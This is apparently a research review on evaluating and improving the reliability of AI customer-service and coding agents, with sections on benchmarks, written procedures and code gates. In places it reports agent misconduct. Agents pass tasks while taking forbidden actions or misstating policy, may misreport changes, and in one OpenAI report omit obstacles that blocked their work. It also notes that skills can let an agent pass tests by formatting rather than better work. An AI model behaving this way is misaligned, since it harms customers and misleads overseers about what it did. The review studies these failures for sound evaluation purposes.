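| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% → 9% | 78% | 18% → 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the counted successes were corrupt. GPT-5 stayed in first place, but the other two models swapped positions in the shop, where Mistral went from 7 points ahead of Kimi to 11 points behind. Pass^4 fell especially steeply because a task now needs four clean runs in a row.

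### How far to trust the corrupt-success rates

GPT-5 judged every run, including its own. People read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline and confirmed 94% to 95% of them. Removing the false alarms would lower GPT-5's corrupt share there only from 27% to about 25%. But they checked only violations that GPT-5 had flagged, and nobody measured how many it had missed. If GPT-5 tends to overlook its own kind of mistake, its lead is exaggerated. The swap between Kimi and Mistral is more reliable, since neither was the judge.

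A bigger problem with the headline figure is that the gate gives all violations equal weight. At the airline, forbidden actions made up 35% of GPT-5's violations and 24% of Mistral's. Misstatements of policy or data, which leave the airline's records correct, made up 35% for GPT-5 and 55% for Mistral. The share of successes in which the agent did something forbidden must therefore be well below 78%.

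The benchmark also adds noise. Cao and colleagues found tasks whose definitions left out a legitimate way of helping the customer, and cases where one part of the scoring accepted such an alternative while the database comparison rejected it. Sometimes the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to act. If the correct outcome was an unchanged database, the agent received credit only because the conversation ended before it could make the wrong change. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

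Later work relies less on a model's judgement. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) applied four checks to runs that benchmarks had scored as passes. They reran the benchmark's own grader, traced where the answer's values came from, compared the agent's final claim with the regraded result, and repeated the task five times. Only 19 of 84 passes on a benchmark of professional tasks held up, as did 42% of 180 passes on Terminal-Bench. Most of the rejected passes failed a check that needed no model. These shares aren't comparable with the corruption rates, though, because a pass is also rejected if the grader can't run offline or if the repeated runs disagree, which was the main cause of rejection on Terminal-Bench.

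*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) uses no model judge. Its 20 tasks require an agent to repair a live software system. One group of checks measures whether the service recovers under continuing traffic. Another restarts the service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds, and confirms that the agent stayed within its permitted scope and left protected data intact. An agent therefore can't pass by emptying a queue or switching off traffic. The best configuration passed in 64.3% of runs. Checks like these work when a program can observe whether the agent followed a rule, but a person or a model still has to judge whether an agent explained a refund policy correctly.

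### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing assess reliability, and drew out four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when someone rephrases the request, a tool fails or a data format changes.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and separates its successes from its failures.
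- Safety is how often it breaks a constraint, and how much harm results.

They define twelve metrics across these dimensions. The one for consistent outcomes uses *p̂*, the share of runs in which the agent solved a given task:

Outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0.36 if the agent solves it in four of five runs. Unlike pass^k, this metric doesn't necessarily rise with the success rate, so an agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it 80% of the time gets a lower score. Scores based on only five runs are also somewhat too high, since an agent with a true 50% chance of solving a task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

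The safety score multiplies frequency by severity:

Safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent scores 0.95 whether it commits medium violations in 10% of runs or serious ones in 5%. Because averages can hide rare disasters in this way, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and treat it as a separate constraint.

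They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. Over that period, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Most models handled injected tool faults well, but many were sensitive to harmless rewording of the instructions. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

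Enough capability would eventually make an agent's outcomes reliable, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. While agents still fail sometimes, the slow growth of the overall reliability score is hard to interpret. A third of that score measures consistency, including in the order of the agent's actions and the cost of each run, so a model that finds several correct routes to a goal loses points. An auditor may care about such variation, but most customers wouldn't. The study also used a single harness for each benchmark and, where possible, the setting that makes a model's output least random.

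### Business tasks repeated twenty times

*One Success Isn't Reliability* reports the largest set of repeated runs on newer models, using a benchmark called Thinkingbox. The benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and IT and HR support at a consulting firm. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated user, follows a written policy and changes records. A verifier then compares the final database with the required one and rejects extra changes as well as missing ones. Each model attempted every task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model.

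| Model | Single-run success | Solved at least once | Solved all 20 times | Same result all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 75% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 20% |

The column for tasks solved all 20 times shows the unbiased pass^20. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports higher figures for most models, such as 30.6% for GPT-5.4, because it raises each task's success rate to the twentieth power. A task solved 19 times out of 20 then scores 36% instead of zero.

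Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are nearly tied on single runs, but Opus 5 solved nearly twice as many tasks on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ even more. Astra failed all 20 attempts on 147 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 31. At least 116 of Astra's 147 were therefore solvable, because Kimi-K3 solved them at least once. On three-quarters of the tasks, Astra's other 19 runs ended the same way as its first.

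This is useful to a company, which could try each kind of request a few times before launch, find most of the kinds Astra fails at, and send those to staff. Kimi-K3's failures are spread across tasks that it usually or sometimes gets right, so customers would encounter most of them.

These results also complicate the finding that consistency has hardly improved, because Opus 5 and Astra are far more consistent than the other models here, including GPT-5.6 Sol. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analytical tasks, has similar results. On one group of 48 tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a pass@3 of 41.7% and a pass^3 of 35.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 had 37.5% and 33.3%, and Claude Sonnet 5 had 47.9% and 29.2%. This is modest evidence, since the gaps between the two scores amount to only three, two and nine tasks. Agents can also be consistent by failing every time, and on another group of tasks 11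 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero.

Few of the failures on Thinkingbox would have been obvious to someone watching. Among 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 81% ended with a normal closing message after the agent had made at least one write action. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no error. About 43% of the failed runs left an extra, unintended change in the records.

The benchmark has limitations. For 477 of the 507 tasks, the verifier does not check what the agent tells the user, so an agent can misreport a correct change and still pass. The simulated user is always cooperative and never changes its mind. It also occasionally invents facts. An audit flagged 6.3% of its replies as unsupported, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. The flagged share was 10.4% in conversations with GPT-5.4 and 1.7% with Opus 5, so the simulated user may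 have caused some of GPT-5.4's inconsistency.

### What to report before deployment

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration that will go into service. For an airline agent with the power to cancel bookings, a useful report would include:

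- the requests, customers and tools that the tests covered, and what counted as a failure, including broken rules in runs that ended in the right state;
- single-run success and pass^k for each kind of request, with *k*, the number of runs and the estimator (Claude Opus 5 averaged 81% on Thinkingbox's retail tasks but 50% on its travel tasks);
- the shares of tasks that the agent solves always, sometimes and never;
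- the number of tasks, and a margin of error that treats the task as the unit;
- violations by type and severity, with those found by a program listed separately from those found by a model;
- how quickly staff notice a wrong action, whether they can reverse it, and how many forbidden actions the controls block beforehand.

The report should also include results for individual tasks, especially when comparing two versions of an agent. In one comparison by Milletarì and Kundu, further training raised a model's average on Thinkingbox's bank tasks by 14.5 percentage points, but its observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. A perfect score on a single task can overstate reliability, since an agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task has a 12% chance of solving it 20 times out of 20.

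How reliable an agent must be depends on whether someone can catch its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. The airline might reasonably let such an agent draft cancellations for staff to approve well before letting it carry them out. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to the prompt, policy, model, tools, skills or workflow and retesting whatever the change affects, because earlier results may no longer hold.

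## Writing procedures by hand and what they add

When tests show which requests an agent gets wrong, the easiest fix is usually to write down how to handle them. How much a written procedure helps depends largely on how much of it the model already knew.

### The parts of a usable procedure

A usable procedure has five parts:

- Its scope is the set of requests it covers. A cancellation procedure should cover a customer who wants to give up her booking, but not one who only wants to fly a day later.
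- Its steps are actions in an order that works, such as reading the reservation before discussing a refund.
- Its checks are the facts that the agent must confirm. Before the agent cancels, the booking must be eligible and the customer must have agreed. Afterwards, the record must show the cancellation.
- Its stopping conditions are the points at which the work is over. One of them should be a refusal that leaves the booking unchanged, or the agent has no correct way to finish with a customer who doesn't qualify.
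- Its fallbacks cover steps that fail. If the cancellation call returns an error, the agent should read the reservation before trying again, because the cancellation may have gone through.

Procedures for human staff often lack some of these parts, because experienced people can fill the gaps. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Texas health centre's instructions for registering patients. Step 4 requires staff to verify all insurance coverage, and step 6 requires them to verify insurance information again. Neither step explains how to do this or why it happens twice, so an agent without a clerk's knowledge of the clinic has to guess.

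### One rule in three forms

In prose, the airline's cancellation rule might read as follows:

> Collect the user ID, the reservation number and the reason. Customers may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class passengers may cancel, and others may cancel only if their insurance covers the reason. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, a human must take over. Get an explicit yes before cancelling.

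Prose is quick to write, and the airline's staff can easily compare it with company policy. It also leaves the model free to interpret cases that nobody foresaw. But the agent has to turn the paragraph into a sequence of steps in every conversation, and it may do so differently each time. The exception for trips already under way comes after the conditions for cancelling, where an agent might miss it. The paragraph also has no instructions for when a call fails.

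A skill is a folder that contains a file named `SKILL.md` and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. For the same rule, the file might look like this:

```
---
name: cancel-booking
description: Use when a customer asks to cancel a flight
  booking. Do not use for changes of date, cabin or baggage.
---
1. Get the user ID, the reservation number and the reason.
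2. Read the reservation. If the customer has flown any part
   of the trip, transfer her to a human and stop.
3. The booking is eligible if at least one of these holds:
   - she booked it in the last 24 hours
     (run scripts/hours_since_booking.py)
   - the airline has cancelled the flight
   - the cabin is business
   - she has insurance that covers the reason
4. If it is not eligible, explain why, change nothing and stop.
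5. Describe the cancellation and wait for an explicit yes.
   If she declines, stop.
6. Call cancel_reservation once.
7. Read the reservation again. If it is still active, do not
   report a cancellation. Transfer her to a human.
```

For the customer who bought a basic economy ticket four days ago, the agent should stop at step 4. The file states the order of the steps and where the procedure can end, and the script does the date arithmetic for the model. But someone has to update the file whenever the policy changes, and the agent has to find the file before it can use it. The file also can't stop an agent from calling `cancel_reservation` at step 1.

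The third form breaks the job into smaller jobs. Planning researchers call this a hierarchical task network. Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, built a system called ProcLLM that reads such networks from a file. In a simplified version of their format, the top of the cancellation network could be:

```
{"handle cancellation request": {
   "subtasks": ["gather facts", "decide eligibility",
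                "carry out decision"],
   "verify": "the booking is cancelled, or the customer has
              received a refusal or a transfer"},
 "gather facts": {
   "subtasks": ["get IDs and reason", "read reservation"],
   "verify": "the notes contain the reason, booking time,
              cabin, insurance and any flights flown"}}
```

The harness keeps the list of unfinished tasks, gives the model one at a time and moves on only when the check for that task passes. The model therefore doesn't have to track its place in the procedure, and it is harder for it to skip reading the reservation. The procedure is also more rigid, since the network above requires the agent to ask for the reason before it reads the reservation, although either order would work. Branches also need care. In a full task network, "carry out decision" could have two methods, one for eligible bookings and one for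 the rest, each with a precondition. Hsiao and colleagues left preconditions out, so in ProcLLM the model would have to choose the branch itself.

A goal graph, the form that Leung and colleagues favour, lists what must be true before each goal instead of listing steps:

```
booking cancelled  <-  customer has agreed, booking eligible
booking eligible   <-  reservation read, reason known
```

The graph fixes the order of steps only where it matters. When something goes wrong, the agent can find the missing prerequisite without replanning the whole job. But these graphs can't contain loops, so they have no natural way to represent "ask again until the reservation number is valid". The four alternative grounds for eligibility have to share one node. A graph that leads only to "booking cancelled" also has no route to a correct refusal, which is what the basic economy customer should get.

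Leung and colleagues worry most that a model will wrongly mark a prerequisite as satisfied. If the agent decides that the booking is eligible when it isn't, the record will show an orderly path through the graph to a forbidden cancellation. For important goals, they recommend requiring evidence from the environment, such as the insurance field in the reservation, rather than relying on the model's judgment.

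### How an agent finds and loads a skill

Keeping every skill in an agent's prompt would soon fill it, so harnesses load skills in stages, an approach usually called progressive disclosure. At the start of a session, the prompt contains only each skill's name and one-line description. If the customer's request matches a description, the agent reads the steps in that skill's `SKILL.md` file. It opens scripts and reference documents only when a step requires them.

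The wording of the description line therefore matters. "Helps with bookings" would match almost every conversation at an airline, while "processes fare-rule exceptions" might match none.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted about two million publicly available skills. Most of those they could download were a single file, and the main instructions had a median length of roughly 1,200 tokens. The average score on their own quality scale was 6.2 out of 12.

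Agents usually find the skills they need when the folder contains only a few relevant ones, but finding them in a large collection is harder. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran the SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions, first instructing agents to load the right skills, then letting them choose, then adding irrelevant skills. Success fell substantially across these conditions, although the right skills were always present. When left to choose, the model Kimi loaded skills 86% of the time but solved only 38.9% of the tasks. Even harder conditions required agents to search a collection of 34,000 skills.

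### SkillsBench

SkillsBench measures what a skill adds by running the same task with and without it. Each task runs in an isolated container, and a fixed test script checks whether the result passes. The tasks include comparing hedge-fund filings, detecting network intrusions and analysing flood risk. In a third condition, the model writes a skill from its own knowledge and then attempts the task. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) released the first version in February, and a larger one had replaced it by June. The gains in the table are in percentage points and are calculated from unrounded rates.

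| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks tested | 84 | 87 |
| Model-harness pairings | 7 | 18 |
| Success without a skill | 24.3% | 33.9% |
| Success with a human-curated skill | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Average gain | +16.2 | +16.6 |
| Range of gains across pairings | +13.6 to +23.3 | +4.1 to +25.7 |
| Gain in software engineering | +4.5 | +11.6 |
| Largest gain in any field | +51.9 (healthcare) | +28.8 (natural science) |
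| Tasks that got worse | 16 | 13 |
| Effect of self-written skills | −1.3 on average (5 pairings) | −8.1 to −11.5 (3 pairings) |

The average gain barely changed, even though the newer models succeeded more often without skills than the older ones did. Stronger models don't consistently gain less, either. In the open-source harness OpenHands, GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate without skills (51.5%) and still gained 15.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8.4 and the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, only 4.1. The gain also depends on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands. These models are at least a generation behind the strongest ones of December 2026, which could gain more or less. In October, *Skill∞* (2026) reported a smaller gain on the benchmark, from 45.5% to 56.4%, and again found that self-written skills didn't help (42.9%).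 Skills that a program had optimised did best, at 60.7%.

The results for individual fields are much less reliable. *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the first version, points out that the healthcare figure of 51.9 points is based on two tasks. The revised version has no separate healthcare category.

Skills would also probably add less than 16 points on an arbitrary set of tasks, because the benchmark selects for tasks where skills help. Its checklist for contributors requires a task to be "significantly easier with Skills", and reviewers reject tasks on which skills make no measurable difference. The benchmark's skills are also unusually good, averaging 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills.

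Researchers disagree about how closely the skills fit their tasks. Li and colleagues require skills that cover a whole class of problems, and they screen for leaked answers. But *SkillsBench Review* found that every skill it examined had come from the task's author. One skill for comparing hedge-fund holdings included a script for the second and third quarters of 2025, the same quarters as the task. *SkillsBench Review* concludes that the 16.2-point gain may be an upper bound, which seems right for a company that has to find or write skills before it knows what customers will ask.

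#### When skills make things worse

In the first version, a curated skill reduced success on one task, merging product taxonomies, by 39.3 points. In the revised version, the two worst-affected tasks lost only 7.4 points each, or 4 successes out of 54 runs, which could easily be chance. The 13 tasks that got worse are therefore weak evidence that 13 skills were harmful.

Li and colleagues compared trajectories with and without skills on these tasks and found that some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy method, replaced a better approach the model would have taken on its own, or directed the agent to a solver it couldn't debug. These skills all prescribed a single "correct" method, with no limits on when to use it and no simpler alternative.

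The longest skills, classed as comprehensive, changed success by −2.9 points in the first version and +0.7 in the second, while shorter ones added 10 to 22 points. It is unclear which of the shorter lengths works best, because the second-longest category did best in the first version but worse than both shorter categories in the second. Tasks with four or more skills also gained less than tasks with one to three. These comparisons are across different tasks, so they don't prove that shortening a skill would improve it.

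The ten skills that helped most contained details that an agent could hardly guess, such as scripts with tested default settings, oddities of particular data sources and the exact file format that the test script required. Specifying the file format is useful, but it can also let an agent pass the test by formatting its answer better, without doing better work.

#### Skills that the model writes for itself

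Self-written skills failed for different reasons in the two versions. In the first, models wrote the procedures they thought they needed and then continued with the task. Li and colleagues found that these procedures were often vague, such as "use pandas for data processing" (pandas is a standard data-analysis library). On some specialised tasks, the models didn't realise they needed special knowledge.

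In the revised version, one session wrote the skill and a fresh session had to find and use it. Sometimes the second session never found the skill, sometimes writing it replaced work on the task, and some skills contained errors stated with confidence. The handover thus accounts for part of the loss of 8 to 12 points. *SkillGenBench* (2026) adds that the model writes these skills after seeing the task and uses them immediately, so the experiment doesn't test whether it could build a reusable library. Skills distilled from earlier runs also differ, because a run can supply information that the model didn't have.

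### Context files for coding agents

Software developers often give coding agents a context file, usually named `AGENTS.md`, that describes the repository. Unlike a skill, it goes into the prompt in every session. It typically contains an overview of the code, the commands for building and testing it, and the project's conventions. More than 60,000 public repositories have one.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether context files help agents fix bugs and add features. The agents generated the files for 300 tasks from well-known Python projects, while developers had already supplied them for 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects. Four models each attempted every task once per condition.

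Files from the developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could well be due to chance (*p* = 0.21). Generated files lowered it by 0.5 points on the well-known projects and 2 points on the others, which could also be due to chance. The cost of a run rose by roughly a fifth.

The files did change how the agents worked. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more code. But the overviews of the repository did not help them reach the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere in the repository.

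In July 2026, a smaller experiment produced a similar result. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared three conditions: no context file, the full file in every prompt, and a set of topic pages that the agent could open as needed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53.3% of runs with no file, 55.6% with the full file and 55.6% with topic pages. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.5 were 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. The 288 runs covered only 17 tasks from three repositories, and Khatri calculated that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

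One context file, which warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, did change how an agent worked. Claude ran the full suite 3.7 times per run without context, 2.4 times with the full file and 1.7 times with the topic pages. Its runs were also about 24% shorter with context, though this comparison is based on five tasks and Khatri noticed the pattern only afterwards.

### What the model already knows

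In software engineering, the results of SkillsBench and the context-file studies overlap, even though the two seem to disagree. Gloaguen and colleagues found a gain of 2.4 points, and the *p*-value of 0.21 implies a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the 4.5-point gain in the first version of SkillsBench would fit within that range. Khatri could rule out only effects above about 10 points for Claude and 15 for GPT-5.5. The results differ more between software and fields such as manufacturing, where skills raised success from 1.0% to 42.9% in the first version of SkillsBench.

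The most likely explanation is that a procedure helps when it contains information that the model didn't learn in training and the agent can't easily find. Training data includes a great deal of Python code and advice about working with it. A coding agent can also get most of what the context file contains by reading the repository. Manufacturing procedures are much rarer in training data, and the agent usually can't find them in its environment.

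Customer service follows the same pattern. Removing the policy from τ-bench hurt GPT-4o much more on airline tasks than on retail tasks, where it could rely more on common sense. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated bank with invented products and rules that became part of τ³-bench. Without access to the bank's documents, agents solved only about 2% of the tasks. The explanation also fits the results for self-written skills, since a model that writes down what it already knows gains no new information.

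A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge is missing, because some tasks are hard for reasons that a document can't fix. In the revised SkillsBench, finance tasks started at 19.1% and gained 14.2 points, while natural science tasks started at 42.0% and gained 28.8. Khatri examined runs that had narrowly failed and found that the agents usually had the facts but built the wrong thing. In one run, the agent was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a login had failed. Restoring the real context file fixed none of the failures that Khatri retested.

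Instructions can also help when a model can do something but tends not to. In "Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol" (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The models could presumably already recognize that a missing file was worth mentioning. Such reminders take little effort to add and are worth trying, but they don't always work, as the *MetaAct* experiments showed.

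### Experiments with task hierarchies and goal graphs

With skills and context files, the agent has to track its own place in the procedure, whereas in ProcLLM the harness does this. At each turn, the model receives the current subtask and the relevant files, and it can read, write, append or request verification. If it requests verification, a second call to a language model checks the stated condition. If the condition holds, the harness moves to the next subtask. Otherwise, the model receives feedback and stays on the same subtask.

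Hsiao and colleagues express the expected benefit as an inequality. Splitting a task into *n* subtasks helps if

P(whole task) < P(subtask 1) × P(subtask 2) × … × P(subtask *n*).

If a task is split into four subtasks and a model has a 90% chance of succeeding at each, it will complete all four about 66% of the time. Splitting would therefore hurt a model that already completes the whole task 80% of the time. Tasks are split in the hope that the model will do better on each piece because it has less to attend to.

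They tested this on 43 travel requests simplified from an existing benchmark. For each request, the agent had to choose an outbound flight, a return flight and a hotel. The table shows how often the agent was still correct after each stage.

| Model | Task hierarchy | Outbound flight | Return flight | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 70B | None | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 70B | Human-written | 53.5% | 41.9% | 11.6% |
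| GPT-oss-120b | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-oss-120b | Human-written | 81.4% | 60.5% | 39.5% |

The hierarchy helped a great deal, but errors still accumulated. GPT-oss-120b got the return flight right in 74% of the runs that had the correct outbound flight, and the hotel right in 65% of the runs that had both flights correct.

At the hardest setting of a block-stacking puzzle, the same model succeeded about 70% of the time with a human-written hierarchy and less than 5% of the time without one. The much smaller GPT-oss-20b, given a hierarchy, outperformed GPT-oss-120b without one.

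These gains are probably smaller than the baseline makes them look. Without a hierarchy, GPT-oss-120b often alternated between reading the request and reading the problem description until it ran out of turns. Hsiao and colleagues note that adding a note-taking requirement to the stated goal can reduce this repetition on some tasks, including the blocks puzzle. Part of the benefit may therefore come from breaking the loop, and current models that don't get stuck in it could gain much less.

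Hierarchies written by a model also beat having none, both in the blocks puzzle and in a game about moving units around a map. They were sometimes better and sometimes worse than the human-written ones. This doesn't contradict SkillsBench, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hierarchies for other, smaller models and could give them knowledge they lacked, and the harness made them follow the order.

Leung and colleagues tested goal graphs on 66 Minecraft crafting tasks, with 30 runs of each. A language model built the graph from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. The two hardest groups of tasks were making gold items and making diamond items. With the graph, they report that Llama 3.2-Vision had success rates of 72.3% on gold and 66.1% on diamond, and Gemma 3 had rates of 72.2% and 31.7%. No other method exceeded 11.5% on either group.

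The most useful comparison is with GraphRAG, which stores information as a network of facts about things and their relations. On the easier stone-tool tasks, Llama succeeded 80.0% of the time with the goal graph and 37.8% with GraphRAG. Since both methods drew on the same documents, organising the information by goals and prerequisites must have helped. Minecraft is an ideal case, though, because its recipes, unlike an airline's exceptions for illness, are exact, complete and already written down.

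### Long manuals and scattered documents

Companies rarely have procedures as tidy as a seven-step skill file. SOP-Bench tests agents on standard operating procedures, the manuals that organisations use for routine work. Its original version has 1,811 tasks in ten areas, such as aircraft inspection, patient intake and the classification of dangerous goods. A language model drafted the manuals, and human experts checked them. Nandi and colleagues then made some of the manuals messier by adding background information, outdated alternatives and tools that looked useful but weren't needed.

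In June 2025, an agent that called tools directly completed 27% of the tasks on average, and one using ReAct, in which the model writes out its reasoning between actions, completed 48%. A revised edition with more than 2,000 tasks in 12 areas reports 72.4% for Claude 4 Opus with ReAct, so the original averages are no longer a good guide to what agents can do.

Length alone doesn't explain the difficulty, since most of the manuals have fewer than 1,500 tokens, or about two to three pages. The longest, for annotating driving videos, has about 4,500 tokens and comes with 26 tools. When an agent had far more tools than it needed, it called a wrong one nearly every time. Removing unnecessary tools may therefore be as useful as rewriting the manual.

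In τ-Knowledge's bank, agents must also find the procedure. The average task requires information from 18.6 of the 698 documents and about 9.5 tool calls. An agent can't use any of 51 specialised tools, including ones that change accounts, until it has found that tool's name in a document.

GPT-5.2 reached its 25% by searching the documents through a command line. With exactly the right documents in the prompt, it reached 32.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 did best at about 40%. With the entire collection in the prompt, scores reached at most about 12%. This agrees with the poor results for comprehensive skills in SkillsBench and is a good reason not to paste a whole policy manual into an agent's prompt.

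Many of the remaining failures were procedural. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending. Each request has its own procedure, and neither procedure alone is enough to determine which request to handle first. Many agents followed the order the customer had used. Shi and colleagues attribute about 5% of failures to mistakes of this kind.

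In about another 4%, agents accepted what the customer told them without checking it. In one case, agents correctly filed a dispute and saw that it was still under review. The customer then said the bank had approved all her disputes and asked for the money. Many agents applied the credit without rechecking the status.

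## Checking actions before they take effect

In the simulated bank, a short program could have looked up the status of the customer's dispute and refused the credit. Such a program, called a gate, inspects a proposed action and allows or rejects it before the harness runs it. Gates are ordinary software checks on business rules, like the check that stops a web form from accepting a return date earlier than the departure date.

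### Which rules to enforce in code

A rule belongs in code if a program can decide from the current records whether an action is allowed, the tool would otherwise carry out the forbidden action (as policy-permissive tools do), and a mistake would be hard to undo. The airline's cancellation rule largely meets these conditions, but a rule about how to phrase a refusal doesn't and can stay in the instructions as advice.

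As a gate, the cancellation rule takes only a few lines:

```
before cancel_reservation(id):
    r = read reservation id
    if any flight in r has flown:          reject "Transfer to a human."
    if r was booked in the last 24 hours:  allow
    if the airline cancelled the flight:   allow
    if r.cabin is business:                allow
    if r has insurance:                    allow  # agent judges the reason
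    reject "Not eligible for cancellation. Explain this to the customer."
```

The program reaches the last line for the customer with the four-day-old basic economy ticket, no matter what she tells the agent. The harness doesn't run the call, and the agent receives the message instead of a result.

The insurance line is more lenient than the policy, which also requires the insurance to cover her reason for cancelling. That reason is in the conversation, not the database, so this gate blocks a cancellation only when the records make a violation certain. It also doesn't check whether she explicitly said yes. A stricter gate could block every insured cancellation until someone reviews the reason, but that would delay customers who qualify.

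### Four gates for the airline

Reddy and colleagues tested gates like this one on the corrected versions of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench. The agent, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, attempted each task five times. In 78% of its failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error. Rerunning the agent is a poor remedy for these silent failures because the operator can't tell which runs to repeat.

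The four gates checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change matched the customer's allowance, whether the agent was changing the number of passengers (which the policy forbids), and whether it had read a record before changing it. They used only data the agent could also read. With the gates, successful runs rose from 74 of 250 (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 21.2. In a replication with 15 new random seeds per task, the success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, as pass^5 rose from 8.0% to 26.0%.

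A gate can affect a run only by rejecting something, so the gain should come mainly from tasks in which a gate fired. On the 26 tasks where at least one did, success rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points, from 46.7% to 51.7%. Weighting each change by its share of the tasks gives the overall gain:

(26/50) × 19.2 + (24/50) × 5.0 = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4

The gates can't have caused the 2.4 points that came from tasks where they never fired, and the change on those tasks could have been due to chance. About 10 points is therefore a better estimate of what the gates contributed.

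Reddy and colleagues also audited each gate, and a fifth they had left out of the main test. They counted a rejection as correct if the reference solution also avoided the blocked write. The last column shows how removing each gate from the set of five changed the success rate.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision | Effect of removal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
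| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |
| Basic economy (fifth gate) | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |

They credit almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate. All 161 of its rejections were correct, which is good evidence that it encodes the rule correctly, but the removal figures are too small to establish how much each gate contributed. The baggage gate is clearly faulty, since it blocked 40 updates that the agent should have made. The read-before-write gate's 20 incorrect rejections are more debatable. The reference solution makes the same writes, but an agent that makes them without first reading the record has acted without evidence.

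Gates added little in two further tests. In the online shop, where many of the tools already enforce their own rules, success on eight tasks went from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that made the gates block corrected retries the tools would have accepted. On the function-calling benchmark BFCL, a gate that checked whether the requested items existed never fired in 200 tasks.

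The evidence is less certain for stronger models. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same four gates, but Reddy and colleagues didn't replicate this result, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates fired in 43 of 250 runs, so GPT-5.2 still attempted forbidden writes. It did worse on three of the tasks where the gates fired.

All these gains come from one set of airline tasks. The researchers wrote the gates for those same tasks and didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) partly fills this gap with an independent experiment. A gate built from the same airline policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. Just showing the agent the relevant state raised it to 52%, and a warning the agent could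 override raised it to 49%, so most of the gain didn't depend on blocking actions. The gate made no difference to the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted a forbidden write.

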